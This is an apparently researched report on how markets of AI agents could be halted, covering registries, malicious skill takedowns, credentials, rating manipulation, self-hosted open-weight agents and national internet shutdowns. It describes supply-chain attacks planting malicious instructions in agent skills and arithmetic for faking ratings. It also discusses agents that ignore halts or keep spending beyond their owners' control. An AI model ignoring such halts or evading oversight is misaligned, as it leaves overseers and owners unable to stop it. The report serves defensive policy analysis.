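The official MCP Registry opened in September 2025 and is still labelled a preview. It stores descriptions of MCP servers, while the software itself usually sits in a package registry such as npm or PyPI. The project's maintainers can delist servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but leave up servers with security flaws. A working server that sold real data would not qualify for removal, even if a large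 number of agents rushed to buy from it at once.

Delisting normally changes the server's status to "deleted" and leaves its details readable. Other directories copy the list, and Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* suggests they do so about once an hour. It also recommends that they keep each server's status up to date, but they may continue to list a deleted server. Even a directory that follows this advice could take an hour to show the change. Taking the software down from npm or PyPI prevents new installations from there, whichever directory people used to find it, but has no effect on a service that runs on the seller's own machine.

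ERC-8004 is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains. Each agent gets a token that points to a file describing it. The owner can change the pointer or transfer the token, but the design includes no moderator who can remove an agent. A website that displays the registry can hide an agent, but other websites can keep showing it.

Project NANDA, which began at the MIT Media Lab, is a design for linking many agent directories. A short index entry points to a signed description of the agent, called AgentFacts, which can carry an expiry time. The designers aim for revocation in under a second. That speed would depend on other directories and agents checking for changes and acting on them, since no single operator would control the whole system.

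### What delisting stops

If the MCP Registry delists the seller of shipping data, a company that searches the registry afterward should not find the seller. But the company that buys data every week already has the address in its agent's settings, and MCP messages go straight from buyer to seller, so its purchases continue. Delisting would interrupt them only if the agent looked up the seller again before each purchase.

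Closing the whole registry during a panic could make matters worse. If a false report sent thousands of buyers away from one seller, they would need the registry to find others. Without it, they would all turn to the few rivals whose addresses they already had, and those rivals' prices would rise faster.

### The ClawHub takedown of February 2026

ClawHub is the public directory of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Skills are folders of instructions and scripts that enable an agent to do a new task. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish one. Attackers uploaded skills disguised as cryptocurrency wallets or video tools, with instructions for users to install a "helper" program that stole their passwords.

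Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, by a Chinese security company, gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 27 | The first known malicious skill appears |
| January 31 | Seven attackers upload 386 malicious skills |
| February 1 | The security company Koi discloses the attack |
| February 3 | A notice on GitHub reports that moderators have removed the skills by hand |
| February 5 | 60 malicious skills, with 14,285 downloads, are still available |

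Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills in the ClawHub directory and found 341 malicious ones. Four days after the disclosure, Antiy counted 1,184, a higher number partly because it also searched ClawHub's history. The main removal took about two days from the disclosure and missed some malicious skills.

Attackers could also return under new names. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that moderators removed a skill called "clawhub" on February 3, while a variant called "clawdhub1" stayed up and gained nearly 100 installations. ClawHub seems to have improved since. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 on ClawHub on April 20. By July 15, only 23 of them remained, all labelled malicious or suspicious.

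Removing a listing did not switch off copies that people had already installed. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the software currently checks ClawHub's verdict when it installs or updates a community skill, but the owner has to run a command to delete one. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the skills format has no way to pass a revocation on to installed copies. Even deleting a skill was not always enough. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found early skills that set up a scheduled task, which kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was deleted. Nobody appears to have counted how many installed copies kept running.

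The same problem recurred in August on skills.sh, a directory run by the cloud company Vercel. Attackers published harmless copies of real skills and added malicious instructions six days later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them. By then the skills had more than 1.7 million installations, though some predate the malicious code and one user can account for many. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, users who had installed the skills still had to delete them by hand.

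After the February attack, ClawHub began automatically hiding any skill reported by three different users. This rule worked like a small circuit breaker for a single listing, with a published threshold. But each user could have 20 reports open at once, so someone with three accounts could have hidden 20 competitors' skills.

### Credentials that expire

To end an existing connection, one side has to start refusing the other. A credential gives it a reason to. A credential is a digitally signed statement from an issuer, for example that a certain key belongs to an agent run by a certain company. The seller can quickly check the signature without contacting the issuer, but then it won't know if the issuer has since withdrawn the credential.

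An issuer can revoke a credential early by publishing a list of cancelled ones. Sellers learn of the cancellation only when they next fetch the list, so a seller that fetches it once a day could accept a cancelled credential for almost 24 hours. Sellers could instead check with the issuer at every purchase, but if the issuer didn't answer, they would have to either turn away honest customers or accept credentials that might have been cancelled. Web browsers faced the same choice with websites' certificates and mostly allowed the connection.

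Short expiry times avoid the need to tell others that a credential has been revoked. Since March 2026, new public website certificates have been limited to 200 days, and the limit is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. If an agent's credential lasted one hour, the issuer could end it within an hour by refusing to renew it.

The drawback is that every agent must contact the issuer every hour. A million agents would make about 280 requests a second, which is manageable, but an outage at the issuer would soon stop all of them. The AWS failure of October 2025 lasted more than 14 hours. Short-lived credentials therefore make the issuer a chokepoint by design. A circuit breaker needs a chokepoint, but it also gives attackers and governments a single obvious place to apply pressure.

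Even credentials that last one hour are too long-lived for a 15-minute halt. If agents renewed at the last moment and their expiry times were spread evenly, only a quarter of them would lose their credentials by the end of the halt. If they renewed halfway through the hour, none would. Credentials that lasted one minute would work, but a million agents would then make nearly 17,000 renewal requests a second.

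The issuer could use fewer resources by signing a single "market open" notice every minute. Sellers would refuse to trade without a fresh one. Many servers could hand out copies because the notice would be the same for everyone, but the market would still stop if the issuer failed to sign a new one.

Agents can present a credential in the headers of a web request, the lines that come before its content. The header that names the visitor's software can't prove who sent the request, because any program can copy it. Under a draft standard called Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its request, and the website checks the signature against a key that the agent's operator publishes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on this method.

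Who can revoke approval of a faulty agent depends on who keeps the list of keys. If an operator publishes its own keys, only that operator can withdraw the agent's key. Visa can remove an agent from its list of approved agents, which would give shops that rely on the list grounds to refuse it. In both cases, a shop that saved an old copy of the key would keep accepting the agent until the shop fetched a new copy.

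### Registrations and ratings under ERC-8004

A registry would be more useful in a halt if it showed which agents were active and which could be trusted. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ERC-8004 registries do this. The study covers every registration and rating on three blockchains from the standard's launch in January 2026 to May 13, along with the files linked from those records.

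| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked to one another | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
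| Typical cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. The study's abstract calls these services "live", but the study tested whether the file declared a service, so the number that worked may be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of the entries pointed to no file at all. Some empty entries may be names that owners have reserved for later, but the registry doesn't distinguish them from working agents.

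The ratings are even less reliable. Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate it, even without having bought anything. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its summary function takes a plain average. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm* moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

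Capping ratings at 100 would block higher values, but perfect ratings could still be used to inflate an agent's average. Raising the average of *n* ratings from *m* to *t* would take *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with eight ratings averaging 85 would need four more to reach 90. The typical agent that Xiong and colleagues tested needed only one.

The standard's designers expected users to choose which reviewers to count, with help from services that rate reviewers, rather than treat the plain average as a measure of trust. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. They flagged reviewers as linked if their first funds came from a common source, which could link some unrelated people, such as customers of the same exchange. But the largest linked groups also gave many agents the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation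 than independent opinion.

If buying agents relied on the plain average, someone on Base could therefore spend less than a third of a cent on a false rating that ruined a large seller's score and could start a panic. A halt triggered by falling scores would be just as cheap to set off. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, limiting the influence of each group of linked reviewers, and making ratings cost more when more money is at stake.

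The registries are also a poor guide to who owns an agent. Hodge notes that owners' declarations in on-chain registries are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them.

### Registration as a condition of trade

Voluntary registries can't halt much because agents can trade without them. A government or a group of companies could change that by requiring sellers to refuse any agent without a current credential. Suspending an agent's credential would then stop its trade, even with sellers it already knew. The credential would also distinguish registered agents from ordinary scripts, which an x402 facilitator can't do, and identify an owner to contact. Visa's rule on agent tokens and Denton's proposed register of agents' wallets take the same approach to payments.

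The rule would have to bind sellers as well as agents, but a seller of shipping data that kept trading during a halt would have no licence to lose, unlike a stock exchange.

The main objection is that a self-hosted agent, which runs entirely on its owner's hardware, has no natural issuer. A card network can vouch for an agent that pays by card, and a model provider could vouch for one that uses its model. An owner who needs neither can quickly create a key and sign for the agent personally. The law could require that owner to apply to an approved issuer, but the requirement would work only if sellers checked who had vouched for the agent.

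One owner can also hold many identities. A single ClawHub account uploaded 677 malicious skills, and one Ethereum address received 2,500 agent identities. If an issuer suspended one identity, the owner could switch to another, which would weaken attempts to remove a particular operator or limit how much each agent may buy. This would matter much less in a market-wide halt, because suspending every credential at once would leave the owner with no working spare.

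An issuer could make extra identities harder to get by checking each owner's legal identity or requiring a deposit. At $100 each, deposits for 10,000 identities would tie up $1 million. A hobbyist with one agent could probably afford the deposit, but might not want to hand over a passport to buy a few cents' worth of data. Stricter checks would give such owners more reason to look for sellers that don't require a credential.

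## Self-hosted agents running open-weight models

An owner who objects to identity checks can also avoid most of the companies that might enforce them. A self-hosted agent's software and model both run on its owner's hardware, so no model provider can refuse its requests and no cloud host can shut it down.

### OpenClaw and Hermes

OpenClaw and Hermes, both open source, are the two best-known programs for running a personal agent at home. OpenClaw takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, browses the web, manages files and runs commands. Amplifying's *OpenClaw* reports that a nonprofit foundation now runs the project. The New York AI lab Nous Research launched Hermes in February 2026, and *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reports that it has since overtaken OpenClaw in daily use on OpenRouter. Hermes comes with more than 40 tools, can run on a schedule and writes new skills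 from experience. Reid and colleagues point out that people who use these agents at home can accept the risks themselves, whereas a company's agent usually needs approval from a compliance department.

Both programs are harnesses and need a model to do the planning. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) explains that OpenClaw has adapters for different model services and works much the same way with each. The owner can connect it to GPT or Gemini over the internet, or to an open-weight model on the same computer. To run a local model, a program such as Ollama loads it and answers OpenClaw's requests without sending them outside the machine. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) tested OpenClaw this way with two open-weight models.

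People often call an agent self-hosted when only part of it is. For example, Amplifying's *Hermes Agent* notes that Hermes can run on a rented $5 server, which puts it under a cloud host's control.

| Where the software runs | Where the model runs | Who could switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's computer | A provider's servers (closed model) | The model provider |
| Owner's computer | A company's servers (open-weight model) | The company that serves the model |
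| Rented machine | The same rented machine | The cloud host |
| Owner's computer | Owner's computer | Only the owner |

### Hardware and cost

To run quickly, a model has to fit in the memory of a graphics card (GPU). Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 GB at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each cuts this to 13.5 GB but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The agent also needs memory for its context, the text that the model can take into account at once, which fills with instructions and results during a task. KDnuggets' *Running OpenClaw with Ollama* gives 25 GB of GPU memory as the minimum for OpenClaw with a local model and recommends at least 48 GB. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* suggests Qwen3.6-27B for cards with 24 GB or more.

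Some graphics cards made for video games have that much memory. Nvidia launched the 32 GB RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025, and shops often charged more. Electricity for a computer drawing 500 watts around the clock would add about $54 a month, assuming 15 cents a kilowatt-hour.

The largest open-weight models need far more memory. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Even at half a byte per parameter, the model would fill fifteen 96 GB workstation cards, without counting the memory needed for context. An organization can host a smaller model. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares programmers' use of Claude over the internet with their use of a compressed GLM model on four Nvidia B200 data-centre chips.

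Households rarely save money by running a model themselves. The same study lists MiniMax M3, an open-weight model about 16 times the size of Qwen3.6-27B, at $0.30 per million input tokens. At that price, the $1,999 for a graphics card would buy almost 6.7 billion input tokens, and an agent that read ten million a day would take nearly two years to use them. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* recommends a company's servers to people who want a capable agent quickly, and a local model to those who want privacy and full control. Cost therefore keeps most owners on company servers, where a halt can reach their agents, though frequent halts might lead them to run models themselves.

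### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

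Other measures give somewhat longer lags. The research organization Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for public questions.

Few people could run these leading models at home, and a model small enough for one GPU is much further behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the hardware they need. In September, the best model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top of its index, and the best that fitted on one GPU scored 23 points below.

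*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested 42 models as the planner inside OpenClaw. Thirty of the models ran on companies' servers, and the other 12 ran on a single 96 GB card. The table shows the average scores out of 100 on text tasks.

| Model | Where it ran | One step | Several steps | Several steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol (closed) | Company's servers | 96.1 | 84.0 | 71.3 |
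| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Company's servers | 95.3 | 82.9 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | One GPU | 84.9 | 72.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | One GPU | 56.4 | 32.9 | 27.1 |

Shopping most resembles the tasks with tools, and on those Qwen3.6-27B scored about half as high as GPT-6.1-Sol. The test may understate what a home agent can do, because Liu and colleagues limited the local models to a context of about 32,000 tokens, half of what KDnuggets considers necessary for OpenClaw. They had also dropped any one-step task that an earlier Qwen model solved in all three attempts, which probably lowered the newer Qwen's score on one-step tasks.

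Small models are also improving quickly. Qwen3.5-27B, the previous version at the same size, scored only 27.0 on tasks with tools. A home agent can probably already handle a weekly order for shipping data from a known seller. Its owner doesn't need a better graphics card to benefit from the next version.

### Who runs the open-weight models

Open-weight models are very popular with people who run agents, but most of the evidence concerns models on companies' servers. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. According to OpenRouter, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 21.9 trillion tokens of Hermes traffic in one month, while GPT-6 Luna, the most-used OpenAI model, processed 1.75 trillion.

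All of that traffic goes through OpenRouter to a company's servers, so a company can refuse it, as Anthropic refused calls to Fable 5. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) reported in August that Fireworks, a company that serves open-weight models, was alone processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. But because the weights are public, a customer Fireworks refused could find the same model elsewhere. Halting a popular open-weight model therefore takes the cooperation of every company that serves it, rather than just the developer and perhaps a few partners, as with a closed model.

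Nobody appears to have counted the agents that run entirely on their owners' hardware, since a model run at home leaves no record with OpenRouter or anyone else. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, but this includes rented ones. The best clue is an informal count by the website TechStackups of one forum discussion about replacing Claude or GPT with a local model for programming. DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi came up often, but mostly as models that people rented or wished they could fit on their machines. Of those who described their own hardware, 21 had Apple computers, often with 96 to 128 GB of memory. People in such a discussion are unusually keen on local models, yet many of them still rented the large ones. This suggests that the self-hosted share is small, but the discussion is too little evidence for an estimate.

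### Chinese models inside American companies

Businesses run open-weight models too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. In their November 20 report, the two Republican chairmen compare these models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove, and they expect the models to be harder to find. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

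*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), an article in the news site The Record, names the report's three examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies use Chinese open-weight models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a version of Alibaba's Qwen, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer, so developers' sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use their models.

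Alibaba could not halt Airbnb's assistant by withdrawing Qwen, because Airbnb has its own copy. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the copy runs on an American service provider's computers, so that provider could halt the assistant. A regulator could also find Airbnb easily. Agents that large businesses run on open-weight models are therefore much easier to halt than agents that households run on the same models, even when no AI company can cut off the model.

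The chairmen's 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. During a halt, such a list could help a regulator find the businesses that depend on a faulty model, but it would not cover people running OpenClaw at home. Replacing the model might take much longer than the halt. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model it had embedded in a larger system.

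### What a self-hosted agent still needs

An agent with its own model and hardware can plan without anybody's permission, but it needs an internet connection to trade, and its internet provider can disconnect it. The provider would need some way to know that the agent was there, and would usually have to disconnect the whole household or office. An agent that uses only a model on the same machine is harder to detect, because its calls to the model don't cross the provider's network.

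A self-hosted agent also needs money that sellers accept. Banks and Circle can block its payments no matter where its model runs, and few sellers on x402 currently take an asset without an issuer, such as ether. For now, payment is the chokepoint that best reaches self-hosted agents, although banks and Circle can't tell them from other payers.

Finally, a self-hosted agent needs somebody to trade with. Sellers can turn agents away, and some already do. In November 2026, The Record reported that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. The agent's trading partners may also depend on a model provider, a cloud host or a card network. A halt that stops those partners also stops much of the trade of agents it can't reach directly.

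### If one agent in five is out of reach

The size of this effect is easy to calculate in a simplified market. The figures here are illustrative because nobody knows the real share of unreachable agents.

Suppose a halt stops every agent except a share *s* that it cannot reach, all agents normally trade equally often, and partners meet at random. A trade continues only if both the buyer and the seller are still running. Each is running with probability *s*, so the share of trades that continues is *s*². If *s* is 20%, only 4% of trades continue. Another 32% would have paired a running agent with a stopped one, and the remaining 64% would have paired two stopped agents.

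The result depends heavily on whom the unreachable agents trade with. If they normally do a share *q* of their trades with one another, the share that continues is *s* × *q*. If agents meet at random, *q* equals *s*.

| Agents out of reach | Trades that continue if partners meet at random | Trades that continue if unreachable agents do 90% of their trades with one another |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 4.5% |
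| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% |

Most x402 payments on Base stayed within groups of linked wallets, so random meetings describe them poorly. Unreachable agents might also cluster for ordinary reasons, for example if hobbyists sold data to other hobbyists or used a marketplace that required no credentials. A halt would encourage clustering too, because an agent whose usual seller had stopped would look for one that was still open. If 20% of agents were unreachable, trade during a halt could start at 4% of its normal level and climb towards 20% as those agents found one another. A 15-minute halt would give them less time for this than a day-long one.

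The calculation also assumes that every seller is an agent, but many sellers are ordinary shops or data servers that never call a model. If a halt worked only by cutting off models, those sellers would stay open, and every unreachable buyer could keep buying from them. In the example, 20% of purchases would then continue instead of 4%. A halt on payments would avoid this problem because it stops the money whatever software the seller runs.

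Unequal activity can matter just as much. If the unreachable 20% each traded five times as often as the others, they would account for 56% of all trading, and 31% of trades would continue even if agents met at random. The value of *s* should therefore be the unreachable agents' share of trading, which could be very different from their share of all agents.

### Must a halt reach every agent?

One view is that open weights let some agents ignore any halt. Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A developer could train its model to stop buying when it receives a halt notice, but the House chairmen warn that a few thousand dollars of computing power can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. The agents that kept trading would include those whose owners most wanted to avoid control. These agents could profit while their competitors were stopped, which would give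 other owners a reason to make their own agents ignore the next halt.

The opposing view is that a circuit breaker only has to slow most of the market. Stock market halts don't stop all trading either, as the futures trades of March 2020 showed, yet the exchanges judged that those halts had worked. A panic depends on agents reacting, so removing most of them may be enough to end it.

A second illustration shows when that would be true. Suppose that each panicked purchase normally prompts three more from agents that see the price rise. If a halt stops 80% of agents, and the 20% it can't reach are spread evenly through the market, each purchase prompts an average of 0.6 more. The panic then fades, and each purchase under way when the halt starts leads to only 1.5 more in total. But if 90% of the agents that react to an unreachable agent are also unreachable, each purchase prompts an average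 of 2.7 more, and the panic keeps growing among them.

The argument for slowing most of the market is therefore fairly strong for a panic in which all agents watch the same prices and few are out of reach. It is weaker if the unreachable agents have their own market, although a panic there might do little harm to anyone else. It fails for deliberate harm, such as fraud, because a single agent can do damage without prompting others to act.

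A halt by the providers of closed models also fails if the fault lies in a popular open-weight model. The arithmetic assumes that unreachable agents are no more likely than others to misbehave, but people who run agents at home have only a few good small models to choose from, and several of the best come from the Qwen family. If one of those had a flaw that made agents overbid, the halt would stop healthy agents and leave the faulty ones running. Alibaba could publish a corrected version, but each owner would have to install it.

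## Government internet shutdowns and the cost of stopping everything

Even a self-hosted agent needs an internet connection to trade, and governments sometimes cut that connection for a region or a whole country, usually during protests, wars or elections. Access Now (2026), a digital rights group, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, its highest total, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Most were much smaller than a national blackout, because the count includes cuts to a single district and blocks on a single messaging app. The few national blackouts are the best evidence of what happens when a government stops all online activity in order to stop one kind.

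### How a government cuts the internet

In most shutdowns, a ministry, regulator or security council orders telecom companies to cut internet access. Cloudflare reports that Uganda's regulator gave mobile operators such an order before the January 2026 presidential election. Companies can comply in several ways.

Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If a country's providers withdraw these announcements, computers elsewhere no longer have a path to it. The providers can instead keep announcing the addresses and discard the traffic when it arrives, so the country still looks connected from outside. They can also block everything except an approved list of websites or users, or throttle connections, slowing them until they are almost useless.

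Throttling would be a poor way to stop AI agents. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) examined Iranian web traffic in the week before the January blackout, when users were already reporting unreliable connections. Traffic that seemed to come from people fell to about 35% of its earlier peak, while the share from automated programs rose. A public holiday may explain part of the change, but people also often give up when a page takes a minute to load, while a program can try again.

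### Egypt in January 2011

Three days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's government ordered the country's internet providers to disconnect. Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, they withdrew about 3,500 routes in roughly 20 minutes. The largest providers went offline a few minutes apart, which suggests that each carried out the order separately. Mobile operators also suspended phone calls in parts of the country for about a day.

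One provider, Noor, whose customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, stayed online until January 31. Landlines still worked, so some people used old modems to dial internet providers abroad, and Google and Twitter set up phone numbers that turned voice messages into public posts. The providers restored their routes on February 2, after about five and a half days.

### Iran's two shutdowns in 2026

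Iran's government shut down the internet in January, during nationwide protests, and again on February 28, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. Most of Iran's international traffic passes through a gateway run by the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). Filterwatch (2026), a project that monitors Iran's internet, reports that the Supreme National Security Council ordered TIC to begin the January shutdown.

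Traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC on January 8 and had almost stopped by 18:45, according to Aceto and colleagues. The halt took more than two hours even with one state-controlled gateway. By comparison, the exchanges' halt in March 2020 stopped nearly all US share trading within seconds.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) shows how much of a country's internet a single gateway can cut off from the rest of the world. Between January 7 and 16, the number of machines visible from abroad fell by 98.7% on the state telecom network, 95.5% on commercial providers' networks and 94.4% on mobile networks. These companies run their networks separately, but all depend on the same gateway.

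It was hard to tell from outside Iran whether its internet was on or off. The country kept announcing more than 80% of its address blocks throughout, so services that watch only announcements missed both shutdowns. Counts of visible machines were also misleading. After each shutdown they rose to about 3.6 times the normal level, because equipment at the gateway was sending fake replies for machines that did not exist. Anyone who halts a market of agents would also need more than one way to check that trade had stopped.

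In January the government cut domestic services as well, including text messages, landlines and the National Information Network, which was built to work without the global internet. An Iranian digital rights expert told DW, the German broadcaster, that card machines and cash machines had stopped working, people could not cash cheques, and truck drivers were not delivering goods as usual. Text messages returned on January 15 and 16, domestic apps on January 17 and Google Search on January 18. Broader access followed on January 27, but in mid-February traffic was only 59% of its earlier level.

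Iran's second shutdown lasted 88 days according to Ohlsen (2026), *Natural disasters and government interference*, and 86 or 87 days by other counts, depending on when they start. Libya's shutdown in 2011 lasted nearly six months, as Madory (2026) points out in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, although the monitoring group NetBlocks called Iran's the longest nationwide outage ever (SBS, 2026). Iran could keep the second shutdown going partly because most domestic services still worked, though in mid-March Filterwatch reported disruptions to the domestic banking system.

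### Exceptions and ways around the block

Iran made exceptions from the start. Officials and state media used "white SIM cards", which gave them unrestricted access. A government spokesperson said access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Telecom companies later sold a service called Pro Internet to selected customers. In April, Iran's Chamber of Commerce said 91,000 holders of its commercial cards would receive an invitation to register, according to ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026).

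Other people found their own connections. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that campaigners had smuggled about 50,000 Starlink satellite terminals into Iran since 2022. The government jammed the signals, and in some areas up to 80% of data failed to arrive. One app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth had more than 72,000 downloads in the first three days of the January shutdown.

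A black market in unrestricted internet data developed during the second shutdown. Payande (2026) interviewed ten business owners, technicians and users for *The price of access*, and found that a gigabyte cost up to 40 to 50 times as much as before. Some payments also got through. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that bitcoin activity rose from about 20% of its normal level at the start to over 75% by the end. The figures do not measure whether ordinary households could access their money.

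In September a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab, 2026, *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). A government that loses one chokepoint may therefore turn to another that does even more damage.

Some Iranian services stayed reachable from abroad because their traffic never crossed TIC's gateway. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that about 98% of routes to the cloud company ArvanCloud led to its sites in other countries. An AI agent on a rented machine abroad would also stay reachable from abroad, and it could keep spending while its owner in Iran had no way to check on it or switch it off. A national shutdown could therefore leave some agents running with less supervision.

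### The Rogers outage of July 2022

An accident at the Canadian telecom company Rogers shows how many other services can depend on one network. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecom regulator, describes an outage that began at 4:58 a.m. on July 8, 2022, and lasted 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost mobile or fixed-line service, and many could not call 911. Debit card payments failed across the country because Interac, the national debit network, relied on Rogers. Global News reported that the outage also affected health care and law enforcement.

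Rogers staff had deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. The routers had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. The company had rated the upgrade as high risk, but its software lowered the rating after the earlier stages went well, so nobody tested this change in a laboratory first.

The failure also cut off the Rogers engineers who had to repair it, because they controlled the routers through the same network and used Rogers phones to talk to one another. Rogers had to send staff to the equipment and give them SIM cards from competitors, and took about 14 hours to find the cause. Whoever operates a halt for AI agents would need a separate connection and a separate way to pay for urgent help, or the halt could keep them from reversing it.

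### Estimating the cost

The usual way to estimate the cost of a shutdown is to multiply a country's daily output by the digital economy's share of it and by the number of days lost. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, used this method in 2016 to estimate that a year of shutdowns around the world had cost at least $2.4 billion. NetBlocks offers an online calculator based on a similar idea. Fox News (2026) cites an estimate from this calculator that a shutdown costs Iran $1.56 million an hour, or $37.4 million a day.

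ASL19 sets out how to calculate Iran's daily loss from an internet shutdown. The International Monetary Fund puts the country's annual output at $371.2 billion, or about $1,016 million a day. Officials put the digital economy's share of output at 4%, so the daily loss is 0.04 × $1,016 million, or $40.6 million. Iran International (2026) puts the share at 5% to 6%, which would raise the loss over 88 days from about $3.6 billion to between $4.5 billion and $5.4 billion.

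| Digital share of output | Loss per day | Loss over 88 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | $40.6 million | $3.6 billion |
| 5% | $50.8 million | $4.5 billion |
| 6% | $61.0 million | $5.4 billion |

Other estimates for Iran are similar in size but do not all cover the same losses. The communications minister's figure, worth about $32 million to $38 million a day depending on the exchange rate, includes side effects on other businesses. A Chamber of Commerce official put direct losses alone at $30 million to $40 million a day, and direct and indirect losses together at up to $80 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

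The method can overstate the cost of a short shutdown. It assumes that the whole digital economy stops, though many domestic services may still work. It also treats every missed sale as lost, though someone who can't order shoes on Monday may order them on Tuesday. It can understate the cost of a long shutdown because it gives the eightieth day the same cost as the first. A freelancer in Iran told DW (2026), "Even if I manage to connect, my customers don't." As a shutdown continues, foreign clients find other suppliers, small firms close for good, and investors learn that the government may shut down the internet again.

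By the same arithmetic, cutting off Iran's internet for 15 minutes would cost about $420,000. AI agents worldwide spend less than $4 over x402 in that time, by Hodge's estimate. Agents that shop for people spend far more, but a general shutdown would still be a very expensive way to stop them.

### Whether shutdowns work

Egypt's shutdown did not save the government, and Mubarak resigned nine days after the internet came back. In *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest*, Navid Hassanpour (2014) argues that the shutdown helped the protests spread. People who could no longer follow events online went out to see for themselves, and crowds formed in many parts of Cairo instead of mainly in Tahrir Square. This is a single case, so other causes are hard to rule out. For example, January 28, when the protests spread, was a Friday, and many people were already gathering for prayers.

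Jan Rydzak (2019) studied many more cases in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, following protests in Indian states day by day through 2016. Violent protest tended to escalate more during shutdowns than when the internet stayed on, while the effect on peaceful protest was less consistent. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, so losing the internet pushes people towards violence. But officials may also order shutdowns where they already expect trouble, which would produce some of the same pattern.

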